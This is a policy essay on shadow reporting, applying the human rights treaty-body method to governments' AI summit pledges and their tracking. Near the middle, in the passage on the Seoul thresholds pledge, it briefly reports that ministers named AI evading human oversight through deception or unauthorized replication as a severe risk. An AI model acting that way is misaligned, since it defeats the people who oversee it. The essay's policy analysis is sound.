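# Shadow reporting on governments' AI summit and UN commitments

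## What is a shadow report, and how does it work in human rights?

A shadow report is an independent account, written by civil society organisations, of whether a government has kept its commitments. The practice comes from human rights. A government that joins a UN human rights treaty must report periodically on how it is implementing it, and non-governmental organisations write a second account that readers can compare with the official one. People in the field mostly use the terms "shadow report", "parallel report" and "alternative report" interchangeably.

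Since 2023, governments have made many promises about artificial intelligence at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, in the founding documents of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks), and in UN General Assembly resolutions. Nearly all of these pledges are voluntary and no court can enforce them, so compliance depends a good deal on whether anyone checks. Human rights organisations have decades of practice at checking whether governments keep their promises, and their method gives a fair idea of what the same work would require for AI.

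### What counts as a shadow report

The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports civic groups abroad, defines a shadow report as a supplement or alternative to the government's "official" report. It says civil society groups write these reports after researching how well their government complies with an agreement. The Right to Education Initiative says governments often highlight their progress and play down violations in their own reports, so the committees that read them need to hear about the problems from someone else.

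A shadow report needs a sentence in an official text that the government accepted, and evidence of what the government then did about it. Several similar kinds of writing fall outside this definition. In a self-report, a government covers the same promises but assesses its own work. The makers of a policy index rank countries on criteria they choose, so a country can rank near the top while breaking its promises, or near the bottom after keeping them all. The signatories of an open letter ask a government to act, usually without listing what it has already done. Critics of a summit often argue that the promises were too weak or that the wrong people were in the room, and they may well be right even if every government present did exactly what it said it would.

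Child Rights Connect's *Alternative Report*, a guide for organisations that write to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, advises them to give their shadow reports the same structure as the state's own report. Committee members can then read the two together and compare them with the committee's earlier findings.

### The treaty-body cycle

A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that reviews how states carry out a UN human rights treaty. The committee on economic, social and cultural rights has 18 members, according to ESCR-Net (2023), a network of organisations that work on those rights. The UN secretariat (United Nations, 2014) divides a review into four parts that build on one another: the state's report, the dialogue, the concluding observations and the follow-up. Two further steps, the list of issues and the civil society submission, usually come between the report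 and the dialogue.

1. The state submits its report. The treaty creates this duty. Under article 18 of the women's rights convention, for example, a state must report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. Some governments consult civil society while they draft, and ISHR, the International Service for Human Rights, notes that organisations may choose to disclose at that stage that they plan a shadow report of their own.

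2. The committee sends the state a list of issues, meaning written questions about what the report left out or left unclear, and the state replies in writing. Some committees introduced this step in the early 1990s, according to the United Nations (2010) secretariat. Organisations can write to the committee before it settles the list, which gives a shadow report its first chance to shape the review. Under a newer, simplified procedure the committee asks its questions first and the state's answers serve as the report.

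3. Civil society organisations send in shadow reports for the session itself. ESCR-Net's *How the reporting process works* gives a window of between six and three weeks beforehand. Committee members may use this material or ignore it.

4. Committee members question a government delegation in a public meeting. Organisations can attend, but the members ask the questions, and the delegation replies to them.

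5. The committee publishes its concluding observations, which contain its findings and recommendations. The recommendations do not bind the state in the way the treaty does, though the committee expects the state to account for them in its next report.

6. The committee picks out a few recommendations for follow-up and asks for a written reply on those within a set time. Organisations can then submit again, on whether the reply is accurate. The next state report starts the cycle over.

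Neither the state nor the committee has to answer a shadow report. The state's obligations are to the committee, and the committee is free to disregard what an organisation sends it. The organisation therefore has to persuade a committee member to raise its point. If a member does, a complaint that a ministry could have ignored becomes a question from a UN body to a government that has agreed to be reviewed.

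### Intersex people in Germany

One German case is unusually easy to follow, because an official body in the country under review later set out the whole chain. In June 2007 the German government sent its sixth report to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women, the treaty body for the women's rights convention. It did not mention intersex people, whose physical characteristics do not allow an unambiguous classification as male or female. That omission, according to the German Ethics Council's *Intersexuality* (2012), prompted a German association called Intersexuelle Menschen and its support group XY-Frauen to write to the committee themselves, in submissions dated 2 July 2008. (The Ethics Council advises the German government and parliament.)

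The report described the situation of intersex women, listed the requirements of the convention that Germany was allegedly violating, put questions to the government and recommended remedies. It also included first-person accounts. One contributor, born in 1965 with ambiguous genitalia and a severe heart defect, described how doctors performed a castration at two and a half months without the parents' informed consent, then misled the family about it for years.

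Two committee members raised the subject at the public dialogue in Geneva on 2 February 2009. According to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women's *Summary record of the 880th meeting* (2009), Ms. Šimonović asked why the government had given no information on women whose gender identity had been reassigned, even though alternative reports described their problems. Ms. Pimentel asked what policies enabled intersex and transsexual people to exercise their human rights, and added that no medical intervention should take place without informed consent. The delegation's recorded answers dealt only with transsexual people, not intersex people. One delegate promised that the government would take a transsexual people's association's shadow report into account when it discussed amending the law on changes of name and legal gender.

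The committee returned to the matter later that month in its *Concluding observations of the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2009). It regretted that the government had not responded favourably to calls for dialogue from organisations of intersex and transsexual people, and asked the government to open such a dialogue and "take effective action to protect their human rights". This was one of only two recommendations on which the committee wanted a written account within two years. The other concerned the pay gap between women and men.

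The committee did not cite the association's submission in those paragraphs, so the link rests on the order of events and the Ethics Council's account. The committee's own text does link another recommendation to alternative reports. A committee member, Ms. Neubauer, had pointed out that the government's report did not cover girls in prison, although alternative reports raised concern about girls held in adult prisons. In its concluding observations, the committee expressed concern at "reports received" on this issue and recommended that Germany detain girls only as a last resort.

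In December 2010, two federal ministries instructed the Ethics Council to continue the dialogue with intersex people and review their situation. The Council named the committee's demand as the background to that instruction, although it had already held a public meeting on the subject that June on its own initiative. The government replied in writing in August 2011, and the United Nations issued the reply as *Response to the follow-up recommendations contained in the concluding observations* (2011). The government pointed to its instruction to the Ethics Council when it addressed dialogue with intersex people.

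The organisations then submitted a second report. In *Alternative Report Follow-up Germany 2011*, Böker, Buls and colleagues (2011) welcomed the Council's work but denied that it provided the dialogue with the government that the committee had asked for. They argued that the Council could not enact laws and that no government representative had spoken to the associations despite several requests. They also thought that doctors, medical ethicists and medical lawyers had too much weight in the Council's discussions, since some of them made their living from the treatments at issue. The committee now had two incompatible accounts of whether the dialogue had taken place, when it would otherwise have had only the government's.

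### Five parts, and what AI pledges lack

The association's complaint could get this far because the process already included an agreed text, a duty to report, a fixed calendar, a body that receives the report, and a published finding. A voluntary declaration from an AI summit provides a weaker basis for such a complaint.

| Part | The women's rights convention in Germany | A voluntary AI summit declaration |
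|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | The convention, in force for Germany since 1985 | The declaration |
| Duty to report | Article 18 of the convention | None |
| Fixed calendar | A report at least every four years | A next summit, but no date for accounting for the last one |
| Body that receives the report | The committee | None, and the host changes each time |
| Published finding | Concluding observations | None |

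Reviews can happen later than scheduled. In 2009 the committee invited Germany to submit its next report in September 2014, but the next review took place on 21 February 2017, eight years after the previous one, according to the *Concluding observations on the combined seventh and eighth periodic reports of Germany* (2017). Still, both sides knew that another review would come.

Strictly speaking, only the duty to report is incompatible with a voluntary pledge. Governments could agree on dates, a receiving body and a published assessment without binding themselves in law, and they have done some of this elsewhere. Under the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, governments present voluntary national reviews at a yearly UN forum. But when a pledge is voluntary nobody can insist on any of these parts, and a government that tires of them can stop taking part.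 (Some treaty bodies do take up AI where it touches a right in their own treaty, which is a different matter from receiving reports on summit pledges.)

Shadow reporting on AI pledges is harder because governments have no duty to report on them. A state report may be flattering, but it puts the government's account of what it has done on record, and a shadow report can start from there. For an AI pledge, civil society groups may have to find out the basic facts first. Juan Manuel García, a consultant interviewed for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, gave an example from Argentina. The government created a security unit for AI in 2024, whose remit includes surveillance of social media. Several organisations filed freedom-of-information requests about its use of AI and received no answer. Of the organisations surveyed for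 the study, 45 per cent named the secrecy of those who deploy AI systems as an obstacle to oversight.

A treaty body also settles what the treaty means. Much of the women's rights convention is worded as broadly as any summit declaration, but its committee publishes general recommendations that interpret it. In 2009 the committee told Germany, for the second time, that the government seemed to misunderstand the term "temporary special measures", and referred it to the recommendation that explains it. The summit declarations have no comparable body. If governments promise to cooperate on AI safety, whoever writes a shadow report has to decide what counts as cooperation, and a government that is criticized can dispute that definition.

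### Accountability politics

Only the first of the five parts is in place, so activists have just a text that governments have put their names to. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns across national borders, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink distinguished four tactics activists can use with such a text. In information politics, activists gather credible information quickly and move it to where it will have the most effect. In symbolic politics, they use symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation for an audience that is often far away. In leverage politics, they call on a powerful actor to press a government that they could not move themselves. In accountability politics, they hold a government to what it has already said in public, and use their information to "expose the distance between discourse and practice".

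A good shadow report usually combines these. The association Intersexuelle Menschen gathered medical histories that the government had not, presented some of them as life stories, and submitted them to a committee whose requests the German government took more seriously than the association's own. But the whole submission depended on the convention, because Germany had accepted its terms.

Accountability politics does not need a treaty, however. Keck and Sikkink's leading example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights provisions alongside Western governments. The accords were a political agreement and were not legally binding. Activists in Moscow and elsewhere still formed groups to document violations, and quoted the accords to the governments that had signed them. Activists can use an AI summit declaration in the same way, but they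 would have to find their own audience, perhaps a parliamentary committee, the press or the host of the next summit. It would take separate evidence to show whether such exposure changes what a government does.

### The 2024 shadow report on the US Senate's AI roadmap

The phrase "shadow report" has already been used more loosely in American AI politics. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, published a roadmap for how Congress should regulate AI. A coalition of critics responded the following week (Axios, 2024) with *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), subtitled "Shadow Report to the US Senate AI Policy Roadmap". The coalition included the research institute AI Now, Friends of the Earth and eleven other organisations. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that helped write the report, described it as a "complement and counterpoint"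 to the senators' roadmap.

The shadow report criticised the senators for preparing their roadmap in nine closed forums, where 41 per cent of the participants had ties to the technology industry. It also objected that the roadmap proposed $32 billion of public money for research and development without committing to any regulation. The alternative it offered is mostly a guide to 206 existing resources in eleven categories, from racial justice to climate change. Hendrix's *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* described it as a bibliography of research and proposals, covering several issues that the senators had largely left out.

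This is a rival policy agenda. The coalition wrote that it wanted to offer "an alternative vision" and did not aim to analyse the roadmap in depth. The senators had proposed future legislation and had not reported on their compliance with anything, so the coalition had no official account to correct. There was also no outside body ready to receive a correction.

One part of the document, a timeline, does come close to the human rights practice. It lists Schumer's public statements through 2023, including one that Congress "must move quickly" on AI legislation, and compares them with what he had done by May 2024, which was to release another framework and bring no bills to the floor. A shadow report on the AI summits would have to make the same dated comparison for each pledge and each government.

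## What did governments promise at the AI summits, and which promises can be checked?

Comparing promises with conduct requires knowing who promised what, and this changes from one AI summit to the next. A government that signed at one summit may not have signed at the following one. The series has no charter and no fixed membership. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), it still runs on informal structures, an improvised secretariat and agendas that each host largely sets.

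### Four summits and their signatories

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the United States signed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration is mainly about "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, which the signatories agreed could cause serious harm.

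The UK also issued papers in its own name as chair, including the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A chair's summary gives the host's view of a meeting, so on its own it is poor evidence that any other government promised anything. The same is true of *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK's statement on a smaller session on the second day, where leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies.

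South Korea and the UK ran the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes three main texts, each endorsed by a different group. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same eleven as at the small Bletchley session, signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China took part in the ministers' discussions in person but did not sign their statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it either, while Mexico and New Zealand did.

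France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and widened the agenda to jobs, energy and AI in the public interest. The copy of the closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes their decisions to very different reasons. Four other Bletchley countries (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also absent from the Canadian list.

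The Paris statement is not legally binding. EU member states approved it a few days before the summit, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. It is less clear who signed it. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a version that lists the UN, a consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face alongside governments, includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Anyone holding a government to the statement should check an official copy and note its date.

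India held the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. More governments endorsed its declaration than any before it, and the number kept rising. Nolan (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. A day later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for agricultural development. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Of the original Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reported that about 118 countries took part, so more than twenty attended without endorsing the text.

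Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.

### Separating pledges from everything else

Most sentences in these texts do not commit governments to any particular action. Many state principles, as when the governments at Bletchley affirmed that AI should be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. A government can act against the spirit of such a statement without breaking a specific promise.

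Governments also welcome, note or support work that is already under way. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published, leaders "note" the companies' commitments and "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes. A government with no institute and no plan for one could honestly sign that. Governments also give advice to others, as when the ministers in Seoul encouraged AI developers to consider their energy use.

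The Paris statement reports a good deal that had already been done. Its signatories wrote that founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI, and that the summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time. It would be useful to check whether the platform exists and what it does, but the launch was no longer a promise. The signatories came closer to a promise when they described what the platform would do, such as support digital public goods.

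Company promises need separate treatment because hosts tend to announce them together with the governments' own. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) attributes them to "leading AI organisations". The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that state the point at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In New Delhi, companies also promised the Indian government that they would publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and strengthen testing in under-represented languages. A company that breaks its promise does not put a government in breach of its own, but it is fair to ask the government that received the promise what it did to check.

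These exclusions leave few promises. At Bletchley, governments used the words "we resolve" four times. They resolved to work together on trustworthy AI, to deepen their cooperation on frontier risks and include more countries, to support an international research network on frontier safety, and to sustain a global dialogue and continue research. They also set an agenda that included building risk-based policies in their own countries.

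In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers were "committed" to supporting an environment for innovation, promoting AI education and advancing AI technologies. They used the weaker verb "plan" for their more specific promises to share evaluation datasets and work on thresholds for severe risk. A search for the word "commit" would therefore find the vaguer promises and miss the more specific ones.

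In Paris, the participants reaffirmed a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. They also said they would keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and continue their work on transparency.

The New Delhi declaration offers the least to check. It is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and most of its thematic sections end with governments taking note of a charter, a platform or a playbook. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to member states on 10 February, is almost word for word the final version, so this wording was not the result of a last-minute compromise at the summit.

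### Why the call for AI red lines is not a pledge

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a civil society campaign published a demand that reads much more like a firm commitment than anything from the summits. The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would prohibit outright, with robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

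No government made the demand for an agreement by the end of 2026, though it specifies an actor, an action, a date and a visible result. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, its supporters include more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations. Among them are 11 former heads of state and ministers, but a former head of state can no longer commit a country to anything. If 2026 ends without an agreement, governments will have turned down a request, so a shadow report could not list that as a broken promise.

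A government could have made the demand a pledge by adopting it. The campaign suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration contains none.

"Red lines" can refer to a plan by ministers, a promise by companies or a demand by campaigners, so the three are easy to confuse. Only the ministers' plan is a pledge by governments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* used the phrase for what the ministers promised in 2024, more than a year before the campaign began. The campaign itself cites the companies' Seoul commitments as a precedent.

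### A four-part test

An outsider can check a pledge if it has a named actor, a definite action, a deadline and an observable result. Summit texts usually don't name a specific actor, because "we" means all the signatories together. If 28 parties jointly promise something and it does not happen, each can say it was waiting for the others. A definite action is one that a government could fail to perform. A pledge to "publish" something meets this test, but a pledge to "address" a problem does not, because almost any activity would count. Without a deadline, a government can always answer that the work is continuing. The result must be something people outside government can find, such as a law, a report, a budget line or a meeting.

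The table shows the results of the test for two clauses from each summit. "Partly" under "actor" means the signatories made the promise as a group without saying who would do what.

| Summit | Clause | Actor | Action | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley | "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
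| Seoul (ministers) | "we plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Seoul (ministers) | "developing proposals for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Partly | No | No | No |
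| New Delhi | "we will work to foster shared understanding" | Partly | No | No | No |
| New Delhi | "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" | Partly | No | No | No |

Some of these marks are open to argument. For example, I gave the clause about sharing a low mark, even though "share" is a fairly definite verb, because safety institutes could exchange datasets without telling anyone and "as appropriate" lets a government withhold whatever it likes.

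No clause meets all four criteria. The promise to meet again comes close, but it is barely a promise and requires very little of a government. The test measures how easily someone can check a pledge, not how much the pledge matters.

The Bletchley clause on risk-based policies may be the most useful of the eight for a national organisation writing about its own government. The word "respective" makes each government responsible for its own policies, so it cannot blame the other signatories for its inaction. The organisation would still have to choose a date and define "risk-based policy" itself. The governments also said that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances.

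### The Seoul pledge on severe risks

In the thresholds clause, the ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe if nobody takes adequate precautions. Together they would also define the model capabilities that could create such risks. The ministers' stated "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

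Others soon described this pledge in stronger terms. The UK government titled its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, although the text described an ambition to develop proposals. Computer Weekly reported that the countries had "committed to developing" shared thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presented the Seoul outcome as an agreement that states would define thresholds and agree on how to respond to them. The ministers' statement contains no promise to agree on responses. A shadow report that relied on any of these accounts could accuse governments of breaking a promise they did not make.

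The 27 countries and the EU made this pledge. China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign, so they cannot have broken it. The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, a little under nine months after the ministers signed. The signatories promised to produce proposals, which the statement does not require them to adopt or even publish.

The ministers also gave some indication of what a proposal should contain. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or unauthorized replication. They listed factors to consider in assessing a model, including its safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the setting in which people use it. A paper that only repeated that AI might help someone build a biological weapon would add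 nothing to what they agreed in May 2024. A proposal for a threshold would have to define how much help is too much, for instance by specifying a laboratory task that an untrained person could complete only with the model.

I would call the pledge kept if, before the Paris summit opened, the signatory governments put forward a joint proposal that covered both thresholds and capabilities, and drew on people outside government to prepare it. The best evidence would be the proposal document. If the governments kept it confidential, an agenda, minutes or a reply to a freedom-of-information request could show that it existed. There would be no need to show that the governments agreed with the proposal, since they had only promised something to consider.

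The promise would count as partly kept in several cases. One government or safety institute might have published thresholds without the others. The signatories might have held workshops and consulted experts but not written a proposal by February. They might have defined dangerous capabilities without saying at what level the risk becomes severe, or finished all the work a few months late. A shadow report should state which of these happened, because a government that finished late has done much more than one that only held a workshop.

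The pledge would be broken if the deadline passed with no proposal and no serious joint attempt at one. This is harder to prove, because failing to find a document does not show that it never existed. A shadow reporter would have to ask the governments directly, especially the two co-chairs, and record who replied. Until then, "no evidence found" is a more honest verdict than "broken". A government could also object that it only had a plan and an ambition, and that people often fail to achieve their ambitions. That is a fair defence only if the government can point to some work it did.

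Neither the companies' safety frameworks nor the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, both from the same period, is enough to count as follow-through by governments. The frameworks contain thresholds, but these are the companies' own. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, drew this distinction in Seoul, where she said that companies would set limits beyond which they would not release their models and that countries would work together on where risks become severe. Independent experts wrote the report, which was also due before Paris. Governments could have based their proposals on it, but the ministers treated it in a separate paragraph and expected to produce something further themselves.

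Even a clear verdict on the group would not show much about any one member, because the statement does not assign each country a share of the work. A shadow report on Kenya or Canada would need to establish whether that government attended the meetings, commented on drafts or offered its own proposal.

### Is vague wording the price of agreement?

Many critics think that wording like this makes accountability impossible. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who attended the summit, described the leaked draft of its statement as "vague, fluffy" and without firm commitments. Deccan Herald's opinion piece *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* criticised "hazy goals" such as making AI trustworthy. A government that promises to keep addressing a risk gets credit for signing, and can then cite any conference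 or pilot project as proof that it kept its promise. Critics cannot show that it fell short, because nobody specified how much it had to do.

Others see vague wording as necessary to get rivals to sign at all. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written the month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues considered the series unusually valuable because it had included both the United States and China from the start. They warned that "demanding too much too quickly" could drive participants away, especially with a new administration arriving in Washington, and thought that securing old promises might matter more than strengthening them. Rivals who sign something weak and keep meeting may accept something stronger later.

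The record of signatures only partly supports this second view. New Delhi fits it well, with the weakest text and the most endorsements, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Seoul may fit too, since its statement contained a task with a date and China did not join, though China may have had other reasons. Paris does not fit, because the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even though the statement was vague. According to press reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the American side had objected to any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, so softer wording would not have met its objection. The British government gave vagueness as one of its reasons. A spokesperson told the BBC that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The spokesperson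 also said that the government agreed with much of the declaration, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with.

I think the case for vague wording justifies weak promises better than undated ones. A rival power may well refuse to accept limits on its AI developers, but it is less clear that it would refuse to set a date for reporting on the modest things it has agreed to do. At Bletchley, China accepted a date for the next meeting, and 27 governments later accepted one for the thresholds proposals, perhaps because they had only promised to plan. Some governments would surely resist dates because missing one is embarrassing. But Dennis and colleagues, who were worried about driving countries away, still wanted the Paris summit to hear progress reports on earlier commitments,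 specifically the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. They did not ask for an update on the governments' own thresholds proposals, which were due that same month.

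## Who keeps track of governments' AI pledges?

No official body keeps a record of what became of the pledges from the AI summits. A month after the New Delhi summit, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) called this an "accountability deficit" in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. They found no framework for tracking deliverables from one summit to the next, and warned that without formal monitoring the commitments could become "performative". The four authors come from the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations want civil society to have more say at the summits, so they have an interest in finding fault, but this criticism is easy to check. The New Delhi declaration, for example, has no mechanism for following up its voluntary commitments.

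Outside organisations have occasionally assessed progress on AI pledges. Before the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, included a short analysis of progress since Bletchley in its *AI Action Summit Recommendations* (2024). The Future Society has assessed the Paris summit, and the Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies. University researchers score governments on some of the AI promises they make at the G7 and G20. But as of December 2026, no public tracker appears to list governments' AI summit pledges individually and report progress on each.

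### The missing secretariat

A secretariat is the office that does an international body's daily work, such as keeping its papers and preparing its meetings. Each AI summit host improvises its own secretariat, and the next host starts again. This is probably one reason the published lists of signatories for Paris and New Delhi don't match.

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues, a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described three possible arrangements. Under "light coordination", the host does most of the work, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts, as in the G20. This is cheap and flexible, but they expected records to be patchy and knowledge to be lost between summits. Under a hybrid arrangement, a small core team stays in place while each host shapes its own agenda. A formal secretariat, often inside an existing international organisation, would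 have its own staff and money, and central authority to track commitments between summits.

They recommended the hybrid. For tracking pledges, this is a compromise, because they had assigned that task most clearly to the formal secretariat. They also proposed that ministers and technical experts meet between summits, partly to review progress on earlier commitments.

The formal version would take long negotiations and steady funding, and some governments might not trust the organisation that housed it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that would be an obvious host. Velasco and colleagues also thought that political will mattered more than any particular design. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can fit it to their national interests, and too many rules might remove that incentive.

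The same memo argues that the summits need less machinery than this, because meeting regularly already keeps participants accountable. It gives the example of the companies that promised in Seoul to present their safety frameworks in Paris. But in that case governments set a date for companies. No office was responsible for asking governments for their own proposals on thresholds for severe risks.

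Little had changed eighteen months later. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues noted that the summits now had announced hosts through 2028, but repeated their call for a more durable secretariat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, had been more positive the year before. Its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* described the summits as having moved from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". However, that process has not yet made anyone responsible for tracking past pledges.

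Two civil society groups, the Centre for Communications Governance and the Global Network Initiative, have asked for governments' AI pledges to be tracked. Their February 2026 brief, *From Delhi to Geneva*, recommends evaluating progress on past commitments alongside any new ones. In May, they also asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to track performance against commitments.

Even a well-run secretariat would not produce shadow reports, because governments would fund the secretariat and agree its mandate. But its record would give independent organisations an official account of AI pledges, which they now lack.

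### Partnership on AI's promise to track all four summits

Partnership on AI (PAI) has made the most direct offer to track these pledges from outside. PAI is a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, and it now has more than 150 partner organisations. In *Building Momentum*, published the week after the New Delhi summit, PAI said it would track past and future summit commitments. It wanted to be able to state what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". If PAI did this for each government, it would produce the tracker that Hickok and colleagues found missing.

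On 6 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Partnership on AI (PAI) announced a Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report called "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress" (Partnership on AI, 2026). The Hub is an online platform where organisations describe their actions, their progress and the effects. The report will assess what they submit. Early contributions came from PAI's own partners and include material from BBC StoryWorks, the BBC's commercial content studio, and a series on AI for "middle powers" from the American think tank New America. PAI plans to open the platform to the public in spring 2027.

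The Hub collects what organisations say they have done, arranged around PAI's own strategic plan, whereas PAI's February promise was about commitments. Checking whether Kenya had carried out a promise from Seoul would require an entry on Kenya, and PAI has not said whether it expects ministries to contribute or who would write the entry if they don't.

Partnership on AI says the Hub will launch with its partners and "expand over time" to cover summit outcomes and international governance commitments, but it has given no date for that expansion. Even if the Hub opens at the start of spring, delegates and journalists will have only about three months to use it before the Geneva summit in June, and it may not yet include any government pledges.

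Dismissing the project before anyone can see it would be unfair. Starting with willing partners is a normal way to build a database, and PAI could add a list of summit pledges at any point. Compiling the list is the easy part because the declarations are public and short.

### Self-reports and partner funding

Organisations that have done a lot have good reason to tell the Hub, while those that have done nothing can submit nothing. The database will therefore underrepresent broken promises, and visitors will not be able to tell whether a gap means that nothing happened or that nobody filled in the form. To judge pledges, an editor has to start from the declaration's text, list the governments that signed it, and write "no evidence found" beside each one for which none turns up, even if that government never replied to an email.

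The annual report could correct some of this. PAI calls it independent, and wants a working group that includes people from outside its partner network to guide the method. But PAI says the report will evaluate whether "the actions captured in the Hub" are having real-world results. If no government acted on a pledge, the Hub will contain no action to evaluate. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the field lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. PAI did not explain in the announcement how anyone would verify the entries.

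PAI has used a stricter method before. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, to judge how well 13 developers of large AI models documented the effects of their products. Much of what a developer publishes is also self-reporting, but PAI decided what to look for, so it could notice when something was missing. The same approach would work on governments, many of which publish far more about themselves than AI companies do.

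Funding raises a separate problem. PAI says "additional support from partners" is helping to pay for the two projects, and its partners include technology companies. PAI responds to general concerns about influence in *Transparency and Governance*. It treats its primary corporate funding as general support that donors cannot earmark for a particular programme. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. PAI also raises money from philanthropy, including a $500,000 grant it announced in May 2026 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations.

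These rules are reasonable, but they apply to PAI as a whole and leave some doubt about the Hub. PAI did not name the partners whose additional support is paying for the Hub. There may be little to worry about if they are non-profits, but if they are companies, it is hard to see how money for this particular work fits with the rule against earmarking.

The conflict of interest is clearest for company pledges. All five of PAI's founding companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, so a complete tracker for that summit would require PAI to grade its own founders. The conflict is weaker for government pledges, but AI companies still care a great deal about whether governments set thresholds for severe risks. A partner could benefit without interfering with any finding if the Hub never covered the pledges that companies would prefer governments to forget. PAI could address most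 of this problem by publishing the Hub's funders and choosing the pledges it covers by a fixed rule, such as every clause with a deadline.

### Country rankings

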